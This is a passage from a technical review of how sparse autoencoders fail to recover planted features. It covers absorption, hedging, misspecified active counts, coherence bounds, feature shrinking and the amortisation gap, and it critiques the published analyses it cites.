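Suppose a child feature f₂ fires only when its parent f₁ does, and both have strength 1. In the correct dictionary, an input with both features activates two latents whose values sum to 2. If the child's latent points along (f₁ + f₂)/√2 instead, that latent alone reconstructs the input with a value of about 1.41. The parent's latent must then stay off when f₂ is present, so its encoder learns to respond negatively to f₂. This solution has a lower L1 penalty and fewer active latents than the correct dictionary, and its reconstruction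 is still perfect.

Chanin and colleagues compare absorption with hedging, which needs only correlated features rather than a hierarchy. Widening the dictionary reduces hedging but makes absorption worse. They demonstrated this trade-off with one parent feature, which fired on a quarter of inputs, and three child features, each of which fired on 15 per cent of the inputs containing the parent. An ordinary autoencoder with four latents showed absorption. When they trained the parent's latent to reconstruct the input by itself, as the inner level of a Matryoshka autoencoder does, the latent hedged by adding parts of the child features.

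Absorption and hedging push the parent's encoder in opposite directions, so Chanin and colleagues tried to balance them. In the toy data, giving the inner level a quarter of the outer level's weight in the loss produced nearly correct latents. On Gemma 2 2B, reducing the weight by a quarter at each step inwards improved several scores compared with both ordinary and standard Matryoshka autoencoders. One of those scores, targeted probe perturbation, later proved unreliable in Chanin's tests with planted features, so the gain in sparse probing is better evidence. Chanin and colleagues also show that a single weight can't always balance both errors for every feature.

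Absorption leaves the direction of the parent's latent intact, so direction scores don't reflect the gaps in its firing. In the example with one child, the parent's latent has a cosine of 1 with its feature, but the child's has only 0.71. The recovery rate at a cosine threshold of 0.9 is therefore one half, although both latents are still live. If a parent always appears with a child that has its own latent, the parent's latent never fires, and the count of live latents is one too low.

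Absorption can raise or lower F, even though the network represents the same two features throughout. If the child is present on 20 per cent of the parent's firings, F rises from 1.57 with the correct dictionary to 1.78 with the absorbed one. If the child is present on 90 per cent of them, F falls from 2.00 to 1.30, because the parent's latent is then almost always off.

Bereska and colleagues use the same weights for the encoder and decoder, which they say can prevent absorption. This makes sense, because absorption requires the encoder and decoder to differ. But shared weights don't prevent hedging, because it affects the encoder and decoder in the same way. Chanin and colleagues found that hedging lowers the loss in an autoencoder with shared weights.

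### When too few latents may fire

A dictionary can mix features even if it has a latent for every feature. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) studied what happens when the number of latents an autoencoder activates per input differs from the number of features that are actually active. Researchers usually treat the number of active latents as a free choice, where using fewer makes the dictionary easier to interpret and using more improves reconstruction.

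Their smallest model has five features at right angles in 20 dimensions. Each fires on 40 per cent of inputs, so an average of two are active per input. The first feature is correlated with the other four, which aren't correlated with each other. A BatchTopK autoencoder allowed an average of two active latents per input learned all five features. They then started another autoencoder at the correct solution but allowed it an average of only 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each gained a component of the first feature.

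The component had the same sign as the correlation, and there was no mixing without correlation. Mixing increased as the correlation became stronger or the allowed active count fell. When that count was below 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the features.

The main experiment has 50 features at right angles in 100 dimensions, with random correlations. Firing rates fall in a straight line from 34.5 per cent for the first feature to 5 per cent for the last. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the true active count as 11. (The stated rates add up to 9.9, so one of these figures is probably slightly off.) They trained autoencoders with 50 latents at three active counts:

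- With 11 active latents, the autoencoder learned every feature.
- With 18, it mixed some features but still learned many correctly.
- With 5, every latent was wrong, and those for the most common features were especially poor.

To find out why, they built the correct dictionary by hand and allowed it five active latents too. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained dictionary, which had mixed features. The trained dictionary also had the lower error at every other active count they plotted below the true one, including counts so low that its latents bore almost no resemblance to the features. The standard practice of comparing dictionaries by reconstruction at equal sparsity would therefore lead a researcher to reject the correct one.

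### Why mixing pays

Suppose features i and j are both active, but only latent i may fire. The correct dictionary then reconstructs none of feature j. If latent i tilts slightly towards j, by an amount ε, it recovers some of j, and the squared error on this input falls by about 2ε times the product of the two features' strengths. On inputs where the tilt does harm, the error rises only in proportion to ε², so for a small enough ε the gain is larger than the harm. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use this argument to prove that the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the loss, so training moves away from it.

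The proof doesn't fully explain the experiments. It assumes only that the two features sometimes fire together, so it predicts a positive tilt even when they are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. The trained autoencoders showed no tilt for uncorrelated features and a negative tilt for negatively correlated ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's remark that negative correlation reverses the tilt doesn't follow from their formula, because a product of two positive strengths can't be negative.

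The proof and the experiments probably differ because the proof leaves out the decoder's bias. The bias can supply a feature's average value when its latent is off, as it did for the independent feature in the hedging experiment. Latent i then improves the reconstruction only by correcting departures from that average. The correction is positive if feature j is more common than usual when i fires, negative if it is less common, and zero if the two are independent.

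Their numerical example for two features also has a better solution than the one they consider. The first feature appears alone on 40 per cent of inputs, both appear on another 40 per cent, and only one latent may fire. The correct dictionary has an expected error of 0.4, and the mixed dictionary they consider has 0.154. But a dictionary with one latent for the first feature and one for the pair has no error. This is the absorbed dictionary of the previous example, so allowing too few active latents can encourage absorption as well as hedging.

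Starting with too low an active count and correcting it later doesn't fully fix the latents. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised the count from 2 to 11 during training, many latents stayed wrong, but lowering it from 20 to 11 let the autoencoder learn the correct features.

This is consistent with Bal's finding that recovery was best with the fewest active latents. Bal's smallest setting for TopK was four, while the true number of active represented features was 1.1, so all of Bal's settings were too high. Recovery can fail when either too many or too few latents are active, so a sparser dictionary is not always safer.

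### Finding the active count from the decoder

A dictionary that mixes the same common feature into many latents makes those latents more alike. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore calculate the average similarity between the directions of all pairs of latents:

c_dec = average of |wⱼ · wₖ| over all pairs j ≠ k

where wⱼ is the direction of latent j, scaled to length 1. Calculating it doesn't require the planted features. In the 50-feature model, c_dec was lowest at the true active count of 11, for both BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders. With JumpReLU, a wide range of penalties also gave active counts close to 11 without any adjustment.

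Features at right angles are not in superposition, so the more relevant test puts the 50 features in 40 dimensions, where even the correct dictionary has some similarity between its latents. The minimum was still roughly at the true number of active features. This is encouraging, but 1.25 features per dimension is very mild superposition compared with 21 in SynthSAEBench, and the test doesn't establish that the signal persists at that level.

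A low c_dec also doesn't rule out composed latents. The four diagonals that Anders and colleagues found have the same angles between them as the four true directions, so both dictionaries have the same c_dec. Anders and colleagues added a penalty on similarity between latents to the loss, but for the same reason it didn't correct the diagonals.

The active count at which c_dec is lowest also depends on the dictionary's width. With 25 latents for the 50 features, c_dec was lowest at an active count of 7.6, which is the true count for the 25 most common features alone. The latents were purest near this point but still contained parts of the missing features. The minimum therefore indicates a suitable active count for a given dictionary, but not how many features are active in the layer or how many there are in total.

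Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B. In layer 5, c_dec rose sharply when few latents were active, as in the toy data, but had no clear minimum. The curve had a long shallow stretch with a bend at about 200 active latents, just before the sharp rise. Performance on over 100 sparse probing tasks peaked at about the same point. In layer 12, the minimum was near 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. Llama 3.2 1B had a clearer minimum, like the one in the toy data.

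The probing tasks use labels for real concepts, so they are a useful independent check, although they don't show that the dictionary's latents match the model's true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend c_dec mainly for ruling out active counts that are clearly too low. Most published autoencoders they surveyed had active counts below 100. If the right count for Gemma 2 2B is about 200, many of the dictionaries available for counting features may contain mixed latents.

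The best number of active latents may differ from one latent to another. At 750 active latents in layer 12, most projections of activations onto the latents were closer to zero than at 200, which suggests less mixing. But a group of unusually large projections also appeared. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 was too high for some latents and still too low for others.

### Why co-occurrence cannot easily repair a count

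If dependence between features causes these errors, checking which latents fire together might help correct the count. The entropy-based count F uses only each latent's total activation, so with a correct dictionary it gives 20 for 20 equally active features whether they fire independently or always together. Bereska and colleagues list independence among the assumptions of F and suggest that latents that always fire together are probably pieces of one feature.

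The correction they abandoned would have divided each eigenvalue of the latents' covariance matrix by the sum of all the eigenvalues, and used these shares in place of the latents' shares of activation. A linear encoder shows where the rank limit that stopped them comes from. If the latents are z = W_enc a, their covariance is

W_enc Σ W_encᵀ

where Σ is the covariance of the activations. Σ has only N rows and columns, so at most N eigenvalues of the product can differ from zero, however many latents there are. An effective number based on these eigenvalues can therefore never exceed N.

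Latents that pass through a ReLU can exceed this limit, but a higher rank doesn't make the correction accurate, as three cases with two latents show:

| Two latents | Distinct features | Effective number from eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| Two rare features that always fire together, with independent uniform strengths | 2 | 1.46 |
| Two on/off features, exactly one of which is always present | 2 | 1 |
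| Two copies of one rare feature that take turns firing | 1 | almost 2 |

The correction undercounts the features in the first two cases and leaves the duplicate almost untouched in the third.

Bereska and colleagues propose other methods, such as clustering latents by how often they fire together or measuring their mutual information, which also captures nonlinear dependence. These methods avoid the rank limit, but they still rely on the latents' firing patterns, which the dictionary's errors have already changed. For example, a child feature never fires without its parent, but after absorption their latents never fire together. A nested pair would then look like two mutually exclusive features to a clustering method.

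They also propose using Matryoshka autoencoders and counting only the features that separate from each other across the nested levels. This would add information that a single dictionary lacks. However, the inner levels are narrow dictionaries, so correlated features may already be mixed there. Some features may also appear to separate only because hedging has decreased.

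## What goes wrong when many features are active at once?

Features get harder to recover as more of them fire on the same input, even if they fire independently. Their overlaps add up, so one activation vector can have several sparse explanations.

In the formula used for Conjecture's data, typical interference grows with the square root of the number of active features. In 100 dimensions, with features of strength 1, it is about 0.22 with five active features, 0.45 with 20 and 0.89 with 80. At 0.89, a simple projection often gives as high a value for an absent feature as for a present one.

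In the pentagon, different sets of active features can produce the same activation. If both neighbours of a feature fire at strength 1, their sum is the same as if the feature between them had fired alone at strength 0.62. A method that selects the sparsest explanation would choose the middle feature, so it would miss the two active features and report one that was absent. Barez and colleagues think that overlaps large enough to cause such ambiguity are probably unavoidable in large language models.

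### How many active features have a unique explanation

The classical guarantee depends on the largest overlap between any two directions, called the mutual coherence:

μ = max |dᵢ · dⱼ| over all pairs i ≠ j

Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, considered when a sparse code is the only one possible. If a code has k active entries and

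k < (1 + 1/μ) / 2

then no other code with k or fewer active entries gives the same activation.

To prove this, suppose two different codes of this kind gave the same activation. Their difference v has at most 2k non-zero entries, and Σ vⱼdⱼ = 0. Let v₁ be the entry with the largest absolute value. Taking the dot product of the sum with d₁ shows that v₁ must cancel the other terms, vⱼ(dⱼ · d₁). There are at most 2k − 1 of these, each no larger than μ|v₁| in absolute value, so they can't cancel v₁ if (2k − 1)μ is below 1, which is the same condition.

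The overlap μ can't be arbitrarily small when there are more directions than dimensions. Strohmer and Heath, in *Grassmannian Frames with Applications to Coding and Communication*, give the lower limit for M directions in N dimensions, known as the Welch bound:

μ ≥ √((M − N) / (N(M − 1)))

Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, for which the bound is √(3,100 / 319,900), or 0.098. Then (1 + 1/μ)/2 is at most 5.6, so the guarantee covers at most five active features. For activations that also contain noise, *Identification of Matrices having a Sparse Representation* (2015) gives the condition (4k − 1)μ < 1, which lowers the limit to two.

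Five is optimistic because it is the limit for the best possible arrangement of directions. Korznikov and colleagues drew their directions at random, and the closest of the roughly five million pairs should have a cosine similarity of about 0.5. With μ = 0.5, the guarantee covers only one active feature.

Yet TopK recovered nearly all of these directions with 20 active features, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary for recovery. It has to guarantee recovery for even the worst set of features, and most sets overlap much less. μ also doesn't capture the fact that any 100 of the random directions in 100 dimensions are linearly independent with probability 1. Two different codes with up to 50 active entries each therefore can't give exactly the same activation.

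Exact uniqueness is a weak guarantee in practice, though. There are about 5 × 10⁵¹ ways to choose 20 features from 3,200, and a small error in the activation can make the wrong set fit better. Finding the right set is also hard. *On Sparse Representation in Fourier and Local Bases* (Dragotti and Lu, 2013) notes that for general dictionaries the search is NP-hard when uniqueness is the only assumption, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

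These results also assume known directions, but an autoencoder has to learn them. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that researchers know little about whether trained dictionaries meet any condition that makes their codes unique.

### Shrinking and vanishing features

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analyse the autoencoder itself. They assume that the features are independent and identically distributed, each zero with probability S and otherwise positive. The activation is a = Wx, as in the toy network. The autoencoder has at least as many latents as there are features, uses the same weights V to encode and decode, and has no bias or sparsity penalty:

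z = ReLU(Va)

â = Vᵀz

Their closed-form solution is V = Wᵀ, apart from the order of the latents and any extra latents that go unused. It applies when the features that share dimensions form opposite pairs, triangles or similar regular shapes with equal negative overlaps. The latents are then ReLU(WᵀWx), so each feature's reading includes its overlaps with all the other active features.

These overlaps cause what Cui and colleagues call feature shrinking. In their example, one feature has its own dimension and a strength of 0.5, while two others point in opposite directions with strengths of 1.0 and 0.8. The latents are 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest feature appears weaker than the first, and the third disappears.

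Feature vanishing is the more severe case. When three features arranged as a triangle in two dimensions are active with strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, their latents are 0.3, 0 and 0. Only one latent fires, even though the activation has two dimensions.

The autoencoder isn't responsible for all of this loss. In the opposite pair, the activation contains only the difference of 0.2, so no decoder could recover both strengths. In the triangle, adding the same amount to every strength leaves the activation unchanged, so strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 produce the same activation as 0.4, 0.2 and 0. A search for the sparsest non-negative code would return the second set, which includes only two of the three features. The encoder is therefore responsible only for losing the second feature, because the third was already lost in the network's activation.

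### Does full recovery require extreme sparsity?

Cui and colleagues prove that, as S approaches 1, V = Wᵀ recovers every feature exactly if no two directions have a positive overlap. Nearly every input then contains at most one feature, so features rarely interfere with each other. They also claim that this solution is unique when there are as many latents as features, and conclude that autoencoders generally fail unless features are extremely sparse.

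The closed form does not hold as widely as the theorem states. The theorem covers three or more latents, but in the triangle example V = Wᵀ is not the best solution when four are available. It leaves a squared error of 0.03, while four latents, one in each direction along two axes, reconstruct every point in a plane exactly. The proof shows only that the average error in each dimension is zero, which doesn't establish a minimum.

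The uniqueness claim also fails when four features form two opposite pairs along the axes of a plane. The four diagonals that Anders and colleagues found then reconstruct the activations as perfectly as the true directions do. So even extreme sparsity doesn't guarantee recovery in this model, because the loss has no term that favours sparse codes. The claim covers every arrangement of features, but the proof derives it only for two features at right angles.

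The theorems for ReLU autoencoders also require that no two feature directions have a positive overlap. At most 2N directions in N dimensions can meet this condition, so the theorems cover no more than two features per dimension. This excludes even the regular pentagon, which has 2.5 features per dimension. Cui and colleagues note that TopK and JumpReLU can tolerate some positive overlap.

The examples of shrinking and vanishing don't depend on these theorems. They show that an encoder can get the strengths wrong even when its directions are perfect. This also reconciles much of the theory with TopK's success. Cui and colleagues require every latent to equal its feature's strength, while Korznikov and colleagues only checked directions, which an autoencoder can learn without getting the strengths right on every input.

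A high S isn't enough to meet the sparsity condition. With 200 features and S = 0.99, two features are active on average, and about 60 per cent of inputs have at least two. At S = 0.9999, only about 1 per cent of inputs with any active feature have more than one. In TopK's test, S was over 0.99, but 20 features were active on average.

### The synthetic test and the reweighted autoencoder

To test the theory, Cui and colleagues trained toy networks with 200 features in 20 dimensions and varied S between 0 and 1. They trained ReLU autoencoders with 200 latents on the activations. To score an autoencoder, they encoded each feature of an input separately and counted how many features activated each latent. The average count fell clearly as S rose.

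This trend fits the theory, but the autoencoders may not have caused the problem, because the toy networks also differed at each sparsity. On dense data, these networks can learn mixtures of their inputs, and even a latent that perfectly captures one mixture responds to many features. The score also counts activations rather than comparing directions, so it doesn't give a recovery rate at any particular sparsity.

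Cui and colleagues propose a reweighted autoencoder for data that are not sparse enough. It multiplies the reconstruction error in dimension i by a weight γᵢ:

L = ‖Γ(a − â)‖²

where Γ is a diagonal matrix of the weights. Dimensions that mostly represent one feature get weights near 1, and those where many features overlap get smaller weights. Since W is unknown in practice, the synthetic test used the variance of each activation dimension as its weight.

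At low sparsity, the reweighted autoencoders reconstructed the planted strengths better than ordinary ones did, especially for active features, and had about the same error on the activations. Cui and colleagues show these results in graphs without stating the size of the gain. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, reweighting raised the average interpretability score over 12 layers by 3.8 percentage points, with gains of 0.8 to 6.9 points in individual layers. A milder form of reweighting raised the average by 1.4 points but did slightly worse than the ordinary autoencoder in two layers.

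The gain is weak evidence that reweighting recovers more true features, since the score rates written descriptions of latents and Chanin's random autoencoder did fairly well on a similar score. Reweighting also can't rule out a wrong dictionary that reconstructs the activations perfectly, because an error of zero stays zero under any weights.

### An L1 test with eight active features

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) gives a clearer example of an autoencoder failing on features that are present in the activations. Plascencia planted 256 random directions in 64 dimensions, with about eight features active per input in the densest setting. In other settings, some features could fire only when a parent feature did. The autoencoders had 256 or 512 latents, a ReLU and an L1 penalty.

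None of the 200 main runs recovered the full dictionary at a cosine threshold of 0.95. On average, they matched between 0 and 3.6 per cent of the features, depending on the setting, although reconstruction was nearly perfect. In the densest setting, about 123 of the 256 latents fired on each input. Doubling the training made almost no difference at the best penalty for 256 latents. Plascencia also ran 3,300 shorter fits over a wider range of settings, and none of them recovered the dictionary either.

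Crowding alone doesn't explain this failure, because the typical interference was about 36 per cent of a feature's average strength, less than in the data on which TopK succeeded. The L1 penalty may have been too weak. Plascencia's strongest penalty lowered a lone latent's value by 0.01, less than 1 per cent of the average feature strength, while the weakest penalty that worked for Conjecture lowered it by about 1.5 per cent. However, recovery was worse at Plascencia's strongest penalty than at the next strongest, so a further increase might not have helped.

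### What a one-layer encoder cannot decode

An autoencoder computes its latents in one pass, while sparse coding searches for the best code for each input. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, study the amortisation gap, which is the accuracy lost by using one pass. They prove that if there are more features than dimensions and any two features can fire together, a one-layer encoder must get some codes wrong, even when a search could recover them all.

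In the triangle, for example, the latent for the first feature must equal 1 when that feature fires alone at strength 1, and must still equal 1 when the second or third feature is also active. Its weights must therefore give a reading of 1 for the first feature's direction and 0 for the other two. No weights can do this, because the three directions add up to zero, so the three readings must also add up to zero.

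The general proof uses the same idea. With M features, the encoder's readings would have to form an M × M matrix that is non-zero everywhere on the diagonal and zero elsewhere, so its rank would be M. But every reading passes through N dimensions, so the rank can't exceed N.

O'Neill and colleagues stress that this is a worst-case result about recovering every possible code exactly. An encoder may still recover most codes approximately. It may also detect which features are present without getting their strengths right, as the supervised probes on SynthSAEBench did.

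In their main planted test, O'Neill and colleagues used 16 features in eight dimensions, with exactly three active. They scored codes by the correlation between latent values and feature strengths, the version of MCC that compares values instead of directions. The results depended on what the methods already knew:

- With the true codes as training labels, a two-layer encoder with 1,024 hidden units scored about 0.1 higher than the one-layer encoder.
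- With the true directions given, a two-layer encoder scored nearly 10 per cent higher, and a search for each input did best.
- With neither given, sparse coding scored over 10 per cent higher than the other methods on codes. Both sparse coding and the two-layer encoder found the directions about 10 per cent better than the ordinary autoencoder.

A larger test with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions and 20 active features gave a slightly bigger gap. The test used the true codes as labels, so it tested only the encoder and not whether the autoencoder could learn the directions.

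The comparison with sparse coding may exaggerate the effect of the one-layer encoder. The feature strengths come from a bell curve centred on zero, so half of them are negative, but a ReLU latent can't take negative values. Even a latent that matched every positive strength exactly and was zero for every negative one would have a correlation of only 0.73 with its feature. Sparse coding, as O'Neill and colleagues define it, allows negative values. The gain from the two-layer encoder is better evidence of an amortisation gap, because its latents can't be negative either.

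More flexible inference doesn't always improve recovery, as Matching Pursuit's poor F1 and MCC on SynthSAEBench showed. But most features in that benchmark had no latent, whereas the dictionary in the 16-feature test was large enough for every feature.

The encoder also affects how many latents stay alive. O'Neill and colleagues trained three dictionaries of 16,896 latents on the same layer of GPT-2 small. About 11 per cent of the latents were dead with the one-layer encoder, 22 per cent with the two-layer encoder and none with a form of sparse coding. A count of live latents would therefore give roughly 15,000, 13,200 or 16,900 for the same layer.

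### Overcounts and undercounts

The table shows how each failure affects the two counts for a layer with N dimensions and a dictionary of D latents.

| Failure | Live latents | Effective features, F |
|---|---|---|
| Some equally active features shrink more than others | Unchanged | Falls |
| A feature vanishes on every input | Falls | Falls |
| Latents point both ways along each axis | 2N | Up to 2N |
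| Every latent fires on many inputs | D | Up to D |

The shrinking of latents has a modest effect on F. For example, suppose one feature has its own dimension and two others form an opposite pair, and all three are equally active with uniform strengths. F is close to 3 when they fire rarely, 2.94 when each fires on half the inputs, and 2.59 when all three always fire. If every feature belongs to such a pair, all the latents shrink equally and F doesn't change.

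The error in the third row can make the count too low or too high. In 100 dimensions, such a dictionary can give an F of 200, or two per dimension. That is far too low for the 3,200 equally active features that Korznikov and colleagues planted, but it is twice the correct count for a layer with only 100 features at right angles, where it wrongly indicates superposition. In the fourth row, the count depends mainly on the width the researcher chose, so Plascencia's 256-latent dictionaries could give almost exactly the right total while matching almost none of the features.

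### When a low count is correct

A low count on dense data can also be correct, because networks tend to use less superposition when many features are active at once. Toy networks trained on dense data keep no more distinct directions than they have dimensions, and the compiled Tracr programs also showed no sign of superposition. Bereska and colleagues expect autoencoders to recover the features if a network uses superposition, and they base their measure on this. If autoencoders don't recover them, a low F could mean either that the network has few features or that the dictionary missed them.

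Experimenters can separate these explanations with synthetic activations, because the planted directions stay the same as the number of active features rises. If the features remain equally active, the correct F also stays the same, so any change in the estimate is an error.

Toy networks could provide the same control if the experimenter trained one on sparse data, froze its weights and then gave it denser inputs. The number of features it represented would stay fixed, so any change in F would have to come from interference in the activations or errors in the dictionary. The experimenter could also do the reverse, training networks at several densities and measuring them all on the same sparse inputs. If the dictionaries were equally accurate on every network, differences in F would reflect what the networks had learned to represent.
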